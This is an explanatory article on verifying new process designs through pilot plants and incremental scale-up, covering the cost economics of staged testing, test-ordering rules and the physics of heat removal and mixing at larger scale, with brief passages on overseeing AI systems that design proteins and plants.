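# Pilot plants and incremental scale-up as a cheaper way to verify new designs

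## What is stepwise verification, and which problem does it solve?

Stepwise verification means checking a design through a series of increasingly large tests, each of which the design must pass before anyone pays for the next. Chemical companies have worked this way for about a century. Typically, a chemist first gets a new reaction to run in a glass flask, with a good yield and a clean product. To sell that product by the hundred thousand tonnes, the company needs a plant. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a RAND Corporation study for the US Department of Energy, gathered data on 44 North American process plants, most of which used some new technology. The average plant cost $174.9 million in 1980 dollars, or roughly $700 million at 2026 consumer prices. At the start, the company has only the flask experiment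 and a set of drawings on which to decide whether to spend the money.

### Why reading the design does not settle it

Engineers can verify many designs just by reading them. In *Design Data and the Role of the Pilot Plant* (1962), W.L. Larcamp, an engineer at Union Carbide, explained why a civil engineer rarely doubts that a new bridge will stand. The variables are few, engineers understand how they relate, the properties of the materials are known, and the new bridge closely resembles bridges already in use. Makers of cars and aeroplanes instead build one full-size prototype, then test and correct it before they pay for the factory.

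A company building a chemical plant will build only one, so the plant is both the prototype and the final product, and the company makes the full investment before the first test. Larcamp compared this to "buying a pig in a poke". The reactions also involve many variables, and the properties of mixtures are hard to predict. Such a plant is a first-of-a-kind design, meaning it has no working predecessor similar enough to show how it will behave.

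Merrow and colleagues observed that some problems usually go unidentified however thorough the analysis, yet look obvious afterwards. They quoted one typical remark made in hindsight: "Everybody knows that stuff turns into concrete." A design fault that engineers miss normally appears at start-up, when the whole plant has been built, the crew is on the payroll and the raw materials may already be on site. Some plants with such faults never reach their designed output.

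The generator–verifier gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a solution and judging whether it is good. Judging is usually easier; checking a completed sudoku, for example, takes much less time than filling one in. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training language models, attributes this to the fact that producing an answer requires searching a vast space of possibilities, while judging one does not. The paper adds that where no exact check exists, the judge can only estimate quality, so picking the best-looking candidate raises average quality but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026), on factual knowledge in language models, cites work documenting some tasks where the gap is reversed and models are better at producing answers than judging them.

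A first-of-a-kind plant also reverses the usual gap between the cost of producing a design and the cost of checking it. According to Merrow and colleagues, a full engineering design may take 10 percent or more of a plant's capital cost. Only building and running the plant can fully settle whether the design works, and that takes the rest. Checking the design can therefore cost up to nine times as much as producing it.

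People who supervise AI systems meet the same difficulty when a system's output is a design for something physical. Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily judge unaided, for example by having a second system criticise the first one's answer. These methods help people assess what a design document contains, but they help much less when the missing fact is not in the document, such as whether a trace impurity will build up over six weeks of running. Somebody has to run the process to find that out, and it is cheapest to do so at small scale.

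### The ladder from flask to plant

Chemical engineers usually describe five rungs.

| Rung | What it is | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Bench | Laboratory glassware and small apparatus | Finding out whether the reaction works, and how temperature, pressure and contact time affect the yield |
| Process development unit | A small installation with only the new steps of the process | Testing the uncertain parts without paying for the familiar ones |
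| Pilot plant | A small working version of the process | Producing design data and exposing problems that take time or real equipment to appear |
| Demonstration plant | A plant near commercial size | Showing that the process works before the full investment |
| Commercial plant | The full-size plant | Making the product |

Most of the verification happens in the pilot plant, which its owner builds more for information than for product. Larcamp put the minimum size at 50 to 100 times the bench apparatus, since anything smaller leaves too wide a gap to the commercial plant. Running "real equipment" for many hours reveals problems that are hard to see in a flask: deposits that foul the heat exchangers, residues, the slow build-up of minor contaminants, and trouble with the controls. It also allows a fair test of corrosion, if the builders use the metals they intend for the full plant and hang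 samples of alternatives inside. This is expensive. Larcamp expected the work to take several engineers and a larger number of technicians a year or more, with operators working around the clock. *Pilot Plant Fabrication*, from the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) in Texas, which builds such plants for clients, gives one to five years as the usual length of a project.

Larcamp also advised designers to first write a mathematical model of the process and use it to predict how the pilot plant will perform. If the pilot matches the prediction, they have some reason to trust the model when they calculate the full plant; if not, they must find out why and correct the model. Without a prediction to test, they learn little more from the pilot than a rule of thumb for scaling up.

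A pilot plant can often leave out steps that engineers already know how to scale up. It is "integrated" if it includes every step and every recycle stream, which returns unreacted material to the start of the process. For processes that handle only gases and liquids, a mini-plant can do part of the pilot plant's work. The one in O'Reilly's *Development Stage*, a chapter from a book on industrial scale-up, makes about 0.1 kilograms an hour at a fraction of a pilot plant's cost. If a company plans to skip the pilot plant, the chapter recommends that the mini-plant include every step and recycle stream in the commercial design.

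The demonstration plant comes next and costs far more than a pilot plant. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Utilizing Pilot Plants for Process Development to Bridge the Gap* (2016) explains that the lower cost of a pilot lets operators vary the conditions systematically until they find the range that works best. The reference article *Pilot plant* notes that some industries use the two names interchangeably, and Richard Welch, a vice president at the drug manufacturer Emergent Biosolutions, complained in Biocompare's *Perspectives on Pilot Plants* that people disagree about what "pilot plant" means. The sizes in the table are therefore a rough guide.

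Building progressively larger plants is stepwise verification only if the company stops between them at a hold point, where work doesn't resume until someone with authority has reviewed the evidence. Larcamp described how companies in a hurry tend to start designing the commercial plant while the pilot is still running. When the pilot falls behind schedule, the finished design has to be put on hold until it catches up, and the staff come under pressure to use the pilot to confirm what they have already drawn. Merrow and colleagues found that a review can also come too late if it follows the decision to pay for the full engineering design, because by then management has normally decided to build. Some firms in their study were comfortable going straight from the bench to commercial scale and built a pilot only as a last resort.

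### Steps in size and steps in novelty

The validated range of a design is the set of sizes, conditions and durations in which someone has shown it to work. If a pilot plant reactor ran for 200 hours at 300°C, its validated range is that size, that temperature and 200 hours of operation. An incremental design goes only a little beyond the validated range, in size, number of new steps or both, while a leapfrog design goes far beyond it in one move.

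Size and novelty need separate measures. The scale factor is the ratio of the next installation's capacity, power or exposure to that of the last one tested. A new step is a part of a process or system that has never worked in commercial or operational use. For each plant, Merrow and colleagues separately recorded the scale-up from earlier units and the number of process steps that were new at commercial scale. Their list of what makes technology unproven includes large scale-ups of familiar units as well as new chemical conversions, new equipment and new raw materials.

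Suppose a company already runs a plant that makes 100 tonnes a day in five steps, about the average complexity in the RAND sample. A second plant that makes 150 tonnes a day with the same steps is incremental, because its scale factor is only 1.5 and it has no new steps. A plant that makes 2,000 tonnes a day with the same steps is a leapfrog in size, because its scale factor is 20. A plant that makes 100 tonnes a day but has four new steps out of five is a leapfrog in novelty.

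Each new step needs its own scale factor, measured from the largest version that anyone has tested, because one step can grow far more than the plant as a whole. Suppose the company keeps its 100-tonne plant but replaces a single reactor with a new type that has worked only in a pilot plant. The plant as a whole then has a scale factor of 1 and one new step. According to Chemical Processing's *Pilot Plants Are Getting Smarter and Smaller*, pilots for polymers mostly run at 0.1 to 1 percent of industrial throughput, so a reactor that goes straight from such a pilot into the plant grows by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

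No single number defines "a little" for every field, or even for every reaction. Larcamp thought engineers could often calculate a full-size plant from laboratory data alone when the reaction was slow and took place in a single uniform phase. He considered this close to impossible for polymerisations and catalytic reactions. Merrow and colleagues mention that, very occasionally, a process fails even in a plant that is standard in every respect except a modest increase in size. A design that succeeds in the small test but fails at full scale is a false pass, and false passes are the main reason the size of each step matters.

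### Safety margins, simulations and rollouts

Engineers have other ways of coping with an uncertain design, which people sometimes mistake for stepwise verification. The oldest is the safety margin, such as a bigger vessel, a thicker wall or a more expensive alloy. A margin protects against moderate errors in quantities the designer has already considered. It produces no information and does little against unforeseen problems. A reactor with 30 percent spare volume will still stop if an impurity poisons its catalyst. Margins also waste money on every part that did not need them. Larcamp warned that generous over-design can give "a technical success and an economic failure".

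A simulation calculates the consequences of what its makers already know or assume. This can save a great deal of testing, and companies now pair pilot plants with "digital twins", computer models updated with live measurements. Chemical Processing reports that such models help engineers find the most uncertain parts of a process, and so decide what to test. It still expects most companies to build physical pilots for large innovations, because chemical systems are hard to predict and a working plant reveals the effects of trace impurities and interactions between connected units. The same problem arises in biology, where OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* calls computer-only evaluations of protein models "often of limited value", since a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

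In stepwise verification, the early tests come before the full-size version exists, while the designers can still change it cheaply or abandon it. A gradual rollout is the most similar practice because it also starts small and grows, but it begins after the product is finished. For example, a software company can limit the harm from a fault by releasing an update to 1 percent of its users, then 10 percent, then everyone. By then, it has already paid to develop the update.

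### AI systems as designers

Proteins are the clearest case of AI systems producing physical designs in quantity. Specialised models have designed them for some years, and by 2026 general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, were doing so too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24 of that year, covers the design of small proteins that bind to a chosen target protein, a property many drugs need. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet Phoenix (凤凰网科技), gives the detailed counts. GPT-6.2 designed the protein shapes for five targets, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates for testing. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9 percent) bound their target, with at least one success for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised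 design model, had reported a success rate of 19 percent.

A second experiment stayed closer to proteins that already worked. The models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new versions (70 percent) bound. They also redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, and 179 of 272 (66 percent) still bound the target. The contrast with 10.9 percent is consistent with designs near the validated range succeeding more often, but it is only suggestive because the tasks also differ in other ways.

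Anthropic had reported a higher rate for new binders in August. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes campaigns of one or two days in which Claude models chose the binding sites, ran the design software and ranked the results with no human input into any design decision. Two outside laboratories made and tested the proteins, and 354 of the 1,320 designs with reliable measurements bound, or 27 percent. Anthropic puts the usual rate in the field at 10 to 15 percent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. The ranking results are more informative for oversight. Claude scored its candidates with a combination of structure predictors that had outperformed the individual predictors in a benchmark. Among the designs it placed first, 49 percent bound, so about half failed in the laboratory despite a strong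 computer check.

This hardly matters for proteins, because a laboratory can make hundreds of them at once and discard the failures, and binding is only the first of many tests a future drug must pass. But nobody can build 322 chemical plants to find the 35 that work. If AI systems come to propose plants, reactors, machines or other AI systems as readily as they now propose proteins, their overseers will have few affordable ways to find out which of the many promising designs work.

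One response is for overseers to require AI systems to propose incremental designs, each with a small test, and not leapfrog designs, even when those look better on paper. Such a rule would slow the work and might exclude the best designs. Few authors seem to have addressed it directly. Most of the relevant evidence comes from people checking other people's work on chemical plants, on the reactors that led from the Chicago Pile of 1942 to the plutonium works at Hanford, and in clinical trials, which give a new drug to a few dozen volunteers before giving it to thousands.

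## How does testing small first make checking cheaper?

Suppose a company wants a working plant and has plenty of designs, 30 percent of which would work. Building a plant at full size costs $100 million, and without a smaller test, the company has to build one to find out whether its design works. On average it must build 3.3 plants to get one that works, so each success costs about $333 million. The figures in this example are invented.

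Now let the company build a pilot plant for each design first, at $5 million apiece. Good designs pass the pilot 90 percent of the time and bad designs 30 percent of the time. Out of 100 designs:

| | Good designs | Bad designs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the pilot | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Pass, and go to full size | 27 | 21 | 48 |
| Fail, and go no further | 3 | 49 | 52 |

The pilots cost $500 million and the 48 full-size plants cost $4,800 million, for a total of $5,300 million, or $53 million per design. Since 27 of the plants work, each success costs about $196 million, 41 percent less than before. The company saves money by not building 49 bad designs. It also rejects three good designs without knowing it, but this matters little as long as new designs are cheap.

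The 21 bad designs that pass are false passes, and the saving depends heavily on how many there are. If half of all bad designs passed the pilot, a success would cost $248 million. If about 83 percent passed, the cost would return to $333 million, and above that rate the company would do better to build its designs untested.

A short formula gives the break-even for any set of numbers. Let K be the cost of a full-size plant, c the cost of the pilot and p the share of designs that work, and let t and f be the shares of good and bad designs that pass. A success costs K/p without the pilot and [c + K(pt + (1 − p)f)]/(pt) with it. The second figure is smaller when

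c < K × (1 − p) × (t − f).

The right-hand side is the most the company should pay for the pilot. Here it is $100 million × 0.7 × 0.6, or $42 million, so a $5 million pilot is well worth the money.

The last term, t − f, measures how well the pilot separates good designs from bad. Scannell and Bosley (2016) stress the same gap in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, a study of drug development, and show how it compounds over several stages. Each stage multiplies the ratio of good candidates to bad ones by t/f. The company starts with 3 good designs for every 7 bad ones, and its pilot triples that ratio to 9 for every 7. A second stage that separated the survivors equally well would raise it to 27 for every 7, so 79 percent of the designs reaching full size would work.

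### When a failure costs more than the plant

The calculation so far assumes that when a plant fails, the company loses only what it spent on it. A failed plant may also release something toxic, injure people or leave customers without a product. This extra loss, L, has the same effect on the decision as a more expensive plant, so the most the company should pay for the pilot becomes (K + L) × (1 − p) × (t − f).

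| Extra loss per failure ($ million) | Cost per success without pilot | Cost per success with pilot | Most the pilot is worth | Pilot stops paying when this share of bad designs passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 333 | 196 | 42 | 83% |
| 100 | 567 | 274 | 84 | 86% |
| 500 | 1,500 | 585 | 252 | 89% |

As the loss grows, the break-even in the last column approaches 90 percent, the rate at which good designs pass. If failures are harmful enough, almost any cheap test is worth running, provided bad designs fail it a little more often than good ones. Full-size failures remain common even with the pilot, at 0.8 for every success, down from 2.3.

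### Which test should come first?

A company often has several small tests available, such as a computer simulation, a corrosion test and a long catalyst run. If a design must pass all of them, their order doesn't change which designs pass, but it does change the total cost, because a design that fails one test doesn't need the others.

H. Walter Price formally stated this problem in 1959 for the inspection of manufactured goods. His solution was to calculate the cost of every possible order and pick the cheapest, as described in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model* (Grieshop, 1972). Ten tests have 3.6 million possible orders. In 1960 L.G. Mitten proved that the cheapest order can be found much more simply, by dividing each test's cost by the probability that an item fails it and running the tests from the lowest ratio to the highest. Boothroyd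 (1960) and Kadane (1969) found the rule independently, according to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021).

The proof works by swapping two neighbouring tests. Suppose test A costs a and rejects a design with probability r, while test B costs b and rejects with probability s. Running A first costs a + (1 − r)b on average, because the company pays for B only if the design passes A. Running B first costs b + (1 − s)a on average. Running A first is cheaper when a/r is less than b/s. The swap doesn't affect the cost of the other tests, because the earlier ones have already taken place and a design must pass both A and B to reach the later ones. So swapping saves money whenever a test comes directly before one with a lower ratio, and once no such pair is left, the tests are in Mitten's order.

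| Test | Cost | Chance of rejection | Cost ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $10,000 | 20% | $50,000 |
| Catalyst run | $60,000 | 50% | $120,000 |
| Corrosion test | $20,000 | 10% | $200,000 |

With these numbers, Mitten's order costs $66,000 per design on average. Running the cheapest tests first would put the corrosion test second and cost about $69,000. The catalyst run costs three times as much as the corrosion test but rejects five times as many designs, so it should come earlier.

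When the company needs only one of several designs to work, the rule is instead to test them in order of cost divided by probability of passing, starting with the lowest, according to *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of the field. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a more general version in which the alternatives also differ in how much they might pay.

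Two of the assumptions behind Mitten's rule often fail in engineering. The first is that the tests are independent, so that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing another. A pilot would be useless if its result were independent of the full-size plant's. In the company's case, 70 percent of all designs would fail at full size, but only 44 percent of those that passed the pilot would. The second assumption is that the tests can run in any order, but a six-week catalyst run can't start until someone has made the catalyst. Without independence, or with complicated restrictions on the order, the problem becomes NP-hard, and no known method finds the best order quickly for a long list of tests. For dependent tests, however, Ünlüyurt cites a method that guarantees a cost within four times the minimum.

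### Paying to find out, with the option to stop

Mitten's rule puts compulsory tests in order but doesn't determine whether an optional test is worth running. That depends on the value of the test's information, which is the average result of deciding with the information minus the average result of deciding without it. This difference is the most a decision-maker should pay for the information.

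Suppose the company has only one design, again with a 30 percent chance of working, and a working plant would earn $250 million. Building it straight away would lose $25 million on average, so the company would drop the design and earn nothing. Instead, it can run a pilot first and build only if the design passes, which has a 48 percent chance of happening. A pass raises the chance that the design works to 56 percent, which makes building worth about $41 million on average. The pilot's information is therefore worth 48 percent of that, or $19.5 million, compared with $45 million for a perfect test. After paying $5 million for the pilot, the company is $14.5 million ahead on average.

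Information is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. If 60 percent of bad designs passed the pilot, a pass would raise the chance of success only to 39 percent. The company would still refuse to build, so it shouldn't pay for the pilot.

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, extended this reasoning to projects with many stages. The company pays for each stage as it comes, collects the benefit only at the end, and can stop at any point. At each stage it has a current estimate of the final benefit, μ, and an expected cost of finishing, C. The work still to be done will also remove some uncertainty about the benefit, with standard deviation σ. Roberts and Weitzman assumed that the benefit follows a normal distribution, that σ shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, and that the company reviews the project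 continuously. Under those assumptions it should carry on as long as

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

where Y is a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the right-hand side is the average of Y over the cases in which it is at least μ. Weitzman later conceded that the formula has no simple intuitive story behind it, but its consequences are easy to see in numbers. Let the remaining cost be $100 million. If nothing uncertain is left, the company should continue only if it expects a benefit of at least $100 million. With a σ of $50 million, an expected benefit of $79 million is enough. With $125 million the threshold falls to about zero, and with $150 million it is about −$32 million. The company can rationally continue with a project that it expects to do harm on balance, because it will stop before the end unless the news improves.

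Under the model, a company that can choose the order of its stages should also start with those that reveal the most per dollar, much as in Mitten's rule. Roberts and Weitzman give the examples of a seismic survey before an oil company builds a rig, and wind-tunnel tests on small models of a new aircraft. Such tests hardly reduce the cost of the remaining work, but they remove a great deal of uncertainty. Clinical researchers apply similar reasoning when they plan to end a trial early if too few of the first patients respond.

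*Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, by Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, applies the model to the US government's decision in 1980 on whether to start a crash programme to make liquid fuel from coal. The paper estimates that $10 billion in subsidies would pay for three to five full-size plants, each using a different process, and that this would settle most of the uncertainty about cost. It puts the cost of fuel from coal at about $44 a barrel, compared with $30 for oil. In a single all-or-nothing decision, the government should have gone ahead only if it expected coal fuel to be cheaper than oil by enough to repay the subsidy. With the option to stop, the programme was worth starting even if coal fuel looked likely to cost up to $11 a barrel more than oil. The gap in 1980 was $14, but a modest rise in oil prices would bring it below $11 by 1990. The paper concludes that under plausible conditions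 the government should start the programme, even though coal fuel was unlikely ever to pay.

Much of this advantage depends on being able to stop partway. When Weitzman and colleagues repeated the calculation with only one decision point, after the government had spent all the money, the acceptable gap fell by more than half in every case they tried. They suspected that three or four stopping points would be almost as good as continuous review. If so, a series of increasingly large plants can get most of the benefit with a few real chances to stop between them, but loses much of it with none.

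These results depend on the model's assumption that new information is as likely to lower the expected cost as to raise it, but estimates for new technology tend to rise. Weitzman and colleagues added $10 a barrel to allow for this, a figure they chose by judgement.

### Rejecting bad designs and repairing them

Engineers can use data from a pilot plant to repair a design as well as to decide whether to reject it. If the catalyst stops working after 300 hours because of a trace of sulphur, the company may only need to add a step that removes sulphur.

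Of the 100 designs, 49 bad ones failed the pilot. If engineers can use the pilot data to repair 20 of them, at $10 million each including a second pilot run, the company builds 68 full-size plants and 47 of them work. The cost per success falls from $196 million to about $160 million. Repair matters even more to a company with only one design, because it raises the chance of ending up with a working plant from 27 to 47 percent. Without repairs, a pilot can only lower that chance, by rejecting a design that would have worked.

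Research on test sequences has also moved toward correcting failures. In the original problem, an item that failed a test was rejected. Sampath Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar added rework in *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*. Grieshop studied army training in which a recruit who failed a test could repeat the instruction and try again, and measured the system by its expected cost per successful trainee.

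*Sequential Testing in Product Development* (Thomke and Bell, 2001) models tests purely as a way to find problems, which cost more to fix the later they are found. In the simplest version of the model, the best number of tests is the square root of the avoidable cost divided by the cost of one test. If late discoveries would add $80 million in avoidable costs and a test costs $5 million, the developer should run four tests. Cutting the cost of a test to a quarter only doubles the best number, to eight in this example.

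They also found that the right kind of test depends on how the tests relate to each other. If each test refines the last, developers should pay for a few accurate ones. If the tests find different problems, more tests that are cheap and rough may work better. A series of ever larger copies of the same plant is closer to the first case. This counts against dividing a scale-up into many tiny steps, unless each step can reveal a new kind of fault.

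### When staging costs more than it saves

A pilot is poor if good and bad designs pass it at similar rates. Accuracy matters most when good designs are rare. If only 1 design in 100 works, a design that passes the company's pilot has about a 3 in 100 chance of working, so almost everything the company then builds at full size will fail. If 3 percent of bad designs passed instead of 30 percent, the chance would be 23 in 100. Scannell and Bosley found something similar in their model of drug development, where a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a test's results and the outcome in patients could offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates a laboratory can screen for the same money. A company that makes its pilot less realistic to save money can easily lose more than it saves.

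Delay adds to the cost of a pilot. The $5 million pilot is worth up to $42 million to the company, so it is no longer worth running if the delay costs more than $37 million in lost sales or idle staff. The models of Roberts, Weitzman and their colleagues leave out the speed of development, which makes staging look better than it is when time is short.

Running tests side by side saves time. In the model of Agnetis and colleagues, a deadline is the only reason to do so, because testing in parallel means paying for tests that an earlier failure would have made unnecessary. In *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001) weighed the cost of tests against the time they take, and favoured running tests one at a time when they are expensive and together when they are slow. They point to drug companies, which used to make and test 5 to 10 compounds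 per round and moved to hundreds or thousands once new methods had made each test cheap.

The company can also start engineering the full-size plant while the pilot is still running. This design work costs about $10 million, and the pilot has a 52 percent chance of failing, so on average the company wastes $5.2 million. Starting early is worthwhile if the months saved are worth more than that and the company is still willing to abandon the design if the pilot fails.

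A pilot can also cost nearly as much as the plant. Even a perfect test, one that passed every good design and failed every bad one, would be worth at most $70 million to this company, since 30 percent of its designs would have worked anyway. A demonstration plant that cost $60 million and was no more accurate than the pilot would lose money, unless a full-size failure caused enough extra harm to justify the expense.

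Some designs are so likely to work that testing them isn't worth the money. The $5 million pilot is no longer worth its price once more than about 92 percent of designs are good. Roberts and Weitzman found a similar result for projects in which testing is optional. The company should keep testing only while the expected benefit is within a certain range around zero, and otherwise build or give up. *Optimal Prototyping with Noisy Measurements* similarly concludes that firms should pay for the most precise measurements when their initial uncertainty is moderate. But the threshold for skipping the pilot is higher when a failure would do more harm. For a design that is 95 percent likely to work, the $5 million pilot is worth only $3 million if a failure costs just the plant, but $6 million if a failure does another $100 million of damage.

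## What carries over from a small chemical plant to a large one?

A pilot plant is worth its price only if bad designs fail in it more often than good ones. That depends on how much of the large plant's behaviour appears in the small one. Since the early twentieth century, engineers have had a theory for telling which behaviour reliably appears in the small plant and which can't.

### When a small system predicts a large one

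Sterrett's *Physically Similar Systems* traces the theory back to Galileo, who pointed out that a giant ten times as tall as a man would need much thicker bones in proportion. Weight grows with the cube of height, but bone strength grows only with the square.

Galileo also described a case in which a small system does predict a large one. One can find the length of a long hanging string by counting its swings against those of a string one braccio long (an old Italian measure of a little over half a metre). If the long string swings 20 times while the short one swings 240 times, each of its swings takes 12 times as long, so its length is 12², or 144, braccia.

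This works because the quantity gT²/ℓ is the same for every pendulum that makes small swings, where g is the strength of gravity, T the period (the time per swing) and ℓ the length. Its units cancel out, so it is called a dimensionless number. The physicist Edgar Buckingham published the general rule in 1914, although MIT OpenCourseWare lists earlier versions from 1892 and 1911. An equation that connects n physical quantities, which together involve k basic units, can be rewritten with just n − k dimensionless numbers. Four quantities might matter for a pendulum (its period, its length, gravity and the mass of the weight), and they involve three units (length, time and mass), so one number is enough. The mass drops out because no other quantity has a unit of mass to cancel it.

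Buckingham called two systems "physically similar" when the same equation describes both. In practice, engineers build a model of the same shape and try to match every dimensionless number. If they succeed, they can predict the full-size system's behavior from measurements on the model, whatever the difference in size.

### Why a reactor can't match every number

In a chemical reactor, the fluid flows and reacts at the same time. The Reynolds number describes the flow and equals density × speed × size ÷ viscosity. Flow is smooth at low values and turbulent at high ones. The first Damköhler number describes the reaction and equals the time the fluid spends in the reactor divided by the time the reaction needs.

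Suppose an engineer builds a half-size model of a reactor and runs the same fluid through it. To keep the Reynolds number the same, the fluid must move twice as fast. It then covers half the distance at twice the speed, so it spends a quarter of the time in the reactor. To keep the Damköhler number the same as well, the reaction would have to run four times as fast, but the same chemicals react at the same rate under the same conditions.

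Hulka, in *Scaling of Performance in Liquid Propellant Rocket Engine Combustion Devices*, examines this conflict in rocket engines. Two combustion chambers are exactly similar only if nine dimensionless numbers match, which he calls "practically impossible". Assuming slow flow and no outside forces reduces the nine to five, equivalent to the five that the German chemist Gerhard Damköhler proposed in the 1930s, but the conflict remains. Riekert (1983), in *Maßstabsvergrößerung chemischer Reaktionsapparate*, credits Damköhler with showing in 1936 that chemical reactors of different sizes can't be fully similar.

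Changing the pressure partly solves this problem for gases. If a reaction runs twice as fast at twice the pressure, a half-size chamber at double pressure keeps both numbers the same. But its injectors must shrink to 71 percent of their original diameter, not 50 percent, so the model no longer has the same shape. This doesn't work for liquids, because pressure hardly changes their density.

Engineers therefore use "partial modeling", matching the numbers that matter most for one question and ignoring the rest. A model that suits one question may not suit another. Hulka notes that the best small rocket chamber for measuring performance and heat transfer is not necessarily the best for studying flame stability.

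### Heat removal from 1 litre to 10,000 litres

Many reactions give off heat, which a jacket of cooling water around the vessel carries away. At a steady temperature, the heat produced equals the heat removed:

q × V = U × A × ΔT

Here q is the heat produced per litre, V is the volume, U is the heat that passes through each unit of surface per degree, A is the area of the cooling surface, and ΔT is the temperature difference between the mixture and the jacket.

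Scaling a vessel from 1 litre to 10,000 litres without changing its shape multiplies every length by the cube root of 10,000, about 21.5, and the surface area by the square of that, about 464. The cooling surface per litre therefore falls by a factor of 21.5. If the heat released per litre (q) and the heat-transfer coefficient (U) stay the same, a mixture that was 2°C above its jacket temperature in the flask will be 43°C above it in the large tank.

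In reality q isn't constant, because reactions speed up as they get hotter. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre explains that heat removal rises linearly with temperature while heat production rises exponentially. A reaction that produces heat faster than the equipment can remove it becomes a thermal runaway.

A common rule of thumb is that a reaction's speed doubles with every 10°C rise in temperature. If the mixture follows this rule, the jacket stays at one temperature and the reactants don't run out, a 10-litre mixture settles 5.5°C above the jacket, rather than the 4.3°C the simple formula predicts. At 28 litres, it settles about 14°C above the jacket. Above that size it never settles, because at every temperature the reaction produces heat faster than the jacket removes it.

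A 10-litre test of this process would therefore pass, with only a 1.2°C discrepancy as a warning, and a 100-litre test would run away. An engineer who had predicted each result in advance, as Larcamp advises, might notice the discrepancy. Designers can avoid the problem by adding cooling coils, using a colder jacket or feeding in one reactant slowly, but they have to know that they need to. The Chemical Engineer's *Safety by Design* attributes most of the risks of scaling up to changes in heat loss.

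### Mixing

Larger tanks also take longer to mix. Cleaver, in *Rules of Thumb*, gives formulas for a turbulent stirred tank, and they show that its designer can preserve only some of the small tank's mixing conditions. For a 10,000-fold increase in volume, they give:

| Kept the same | Stirrer speed | Power per litre | Mixing time | Speed of blade tips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power per litre | ÷ 7.7 | same | × 7.7 | × 2.8 |
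| Speed of blade tips | ÷ 21.5 | ÷ 21.5 | × 21.5 | same |
| Mixing time | same | × 464 | same | × 21.5 |
| Reynolds number | ÷ 464 | ÷ 215,000 | × 464 | ÷ 21.5 |

Designers most often keep the power per litre constant. Fast-moving blades can damage delicate materials such as living cells, so designers may keep the tip speed constant for those instead. Matching the flask's mixing time would take 464 times as much power per litre, which is rarely practical.

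Slow mixing does no harm if the reaction is much slower. Cleaver's rule is that the reaction's half-life should be at least eight times the mixing time. In a typical one-litre tank stirred at 600 revolutions per minute, mixing takes about 4 seconds, so the half-life should be at least 31 seconds. At 10,000 litres with the same power per litre, mixing takes 30 seconds and the minimum half-life rises to 4 minutes. A reaction with a half-life of one minute would meet the rule in the small tank but not in the large one, where it could give a different yield.

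### What scales well and what doesn't

| Feature | Does a small test predict it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction chemistry in a well-mixed liquid | Usually | Molecules react at the same rate in a flask and a tank if temperature and concentration are the same |
| Heat removal | Not directly | Each litre has less cooling surface |
| Mixing | Not directly | Large tanks mix more slowly |
| Fixed catalyst beds | In part | The catalyst pellets stay the same size while the vessel grows |
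| Fluidised beds | Poorly | Gas bubbles can grow much larger in a wide vessel |
| Solids | Poorly | Particles jam, and the feed varies from load to load |
| Impurities in recycle streams | Only with a closed loop and a long run | They build up over many passes |

Heat removal and mixing are easier to scale up than catalyst beds, because engineers can calculate how they change with size. *Using Dimensional Analysis to Scale Fixed-Bed Adiabatic Reactors* (2015) describes fixed beds, the most common reactors for catalysed processes, as "deceptively simple" and difficult to scale in either direction. In a fluidised bed, gas blows upward through fine catalyst particles until they move like a boiling liquid. A narrow laboratory tube limits the width of the gas bubbles, but in a wide vessel large bubbles can carry gas past the catalyst before it reacts.

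Solids cause trouble even in simple equipment. *The Lost Art of Technology Innovation in the Process Industry*, by IPA, a consultancy that has studied more than 1,000 projects with new technology, lists problems such as plugging, erosion and "bridging", in which particles form an arch over an outlet and block it. Because these problems are hard to model, anything beyond a modest scale-up is risky. Changes in the feed can also cause surprises. A pilot that runs on one uniform batch of wood chips can't show what happens when a wet load arrives.

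The buildup of recycled impurities depends more on how long a plant runs than on its size. Suppose a trace impurity enters with the feed, and the recycle stream returns 99 percent of it on each pass. The amount in the plant will climb to 100 times what enters in a single pass. If a pass takes two hours, the impurity reaches only 11 percent of its final level after a day and needs about six weeks to reach 99 percent. This buildup would not occur in a pilot plant without the recycle stream, and even with one, a week-long run could be too short to reveal the problem.

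### The tenfold rule

Many engineers use a scale factor of about ten. In *Obtain The Optimal Pilot Plant* (Chemical Processing, 2019), Matt Benz recommends a pilot plant with a tenth of the capacity of the next plant. He considers a factor of 1,000 too large to give much confidence and a factor of 2 too small to produce useful data. Benz works for a company that builds pilot plants, so he has a commercial interest in companies building more of them.

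Geometry gives the rule some support. A tenfold increase in volume cuts the cooling surface per litre to 46 percent of its original value and lengthens mixing by about 70 percent at the same power per litre. These changes are large enough to measure but usually small enough to correct. A thousandfold increase cuts the cooling surface per litre to 10 percent and makes mixing take 4.6 times as long.

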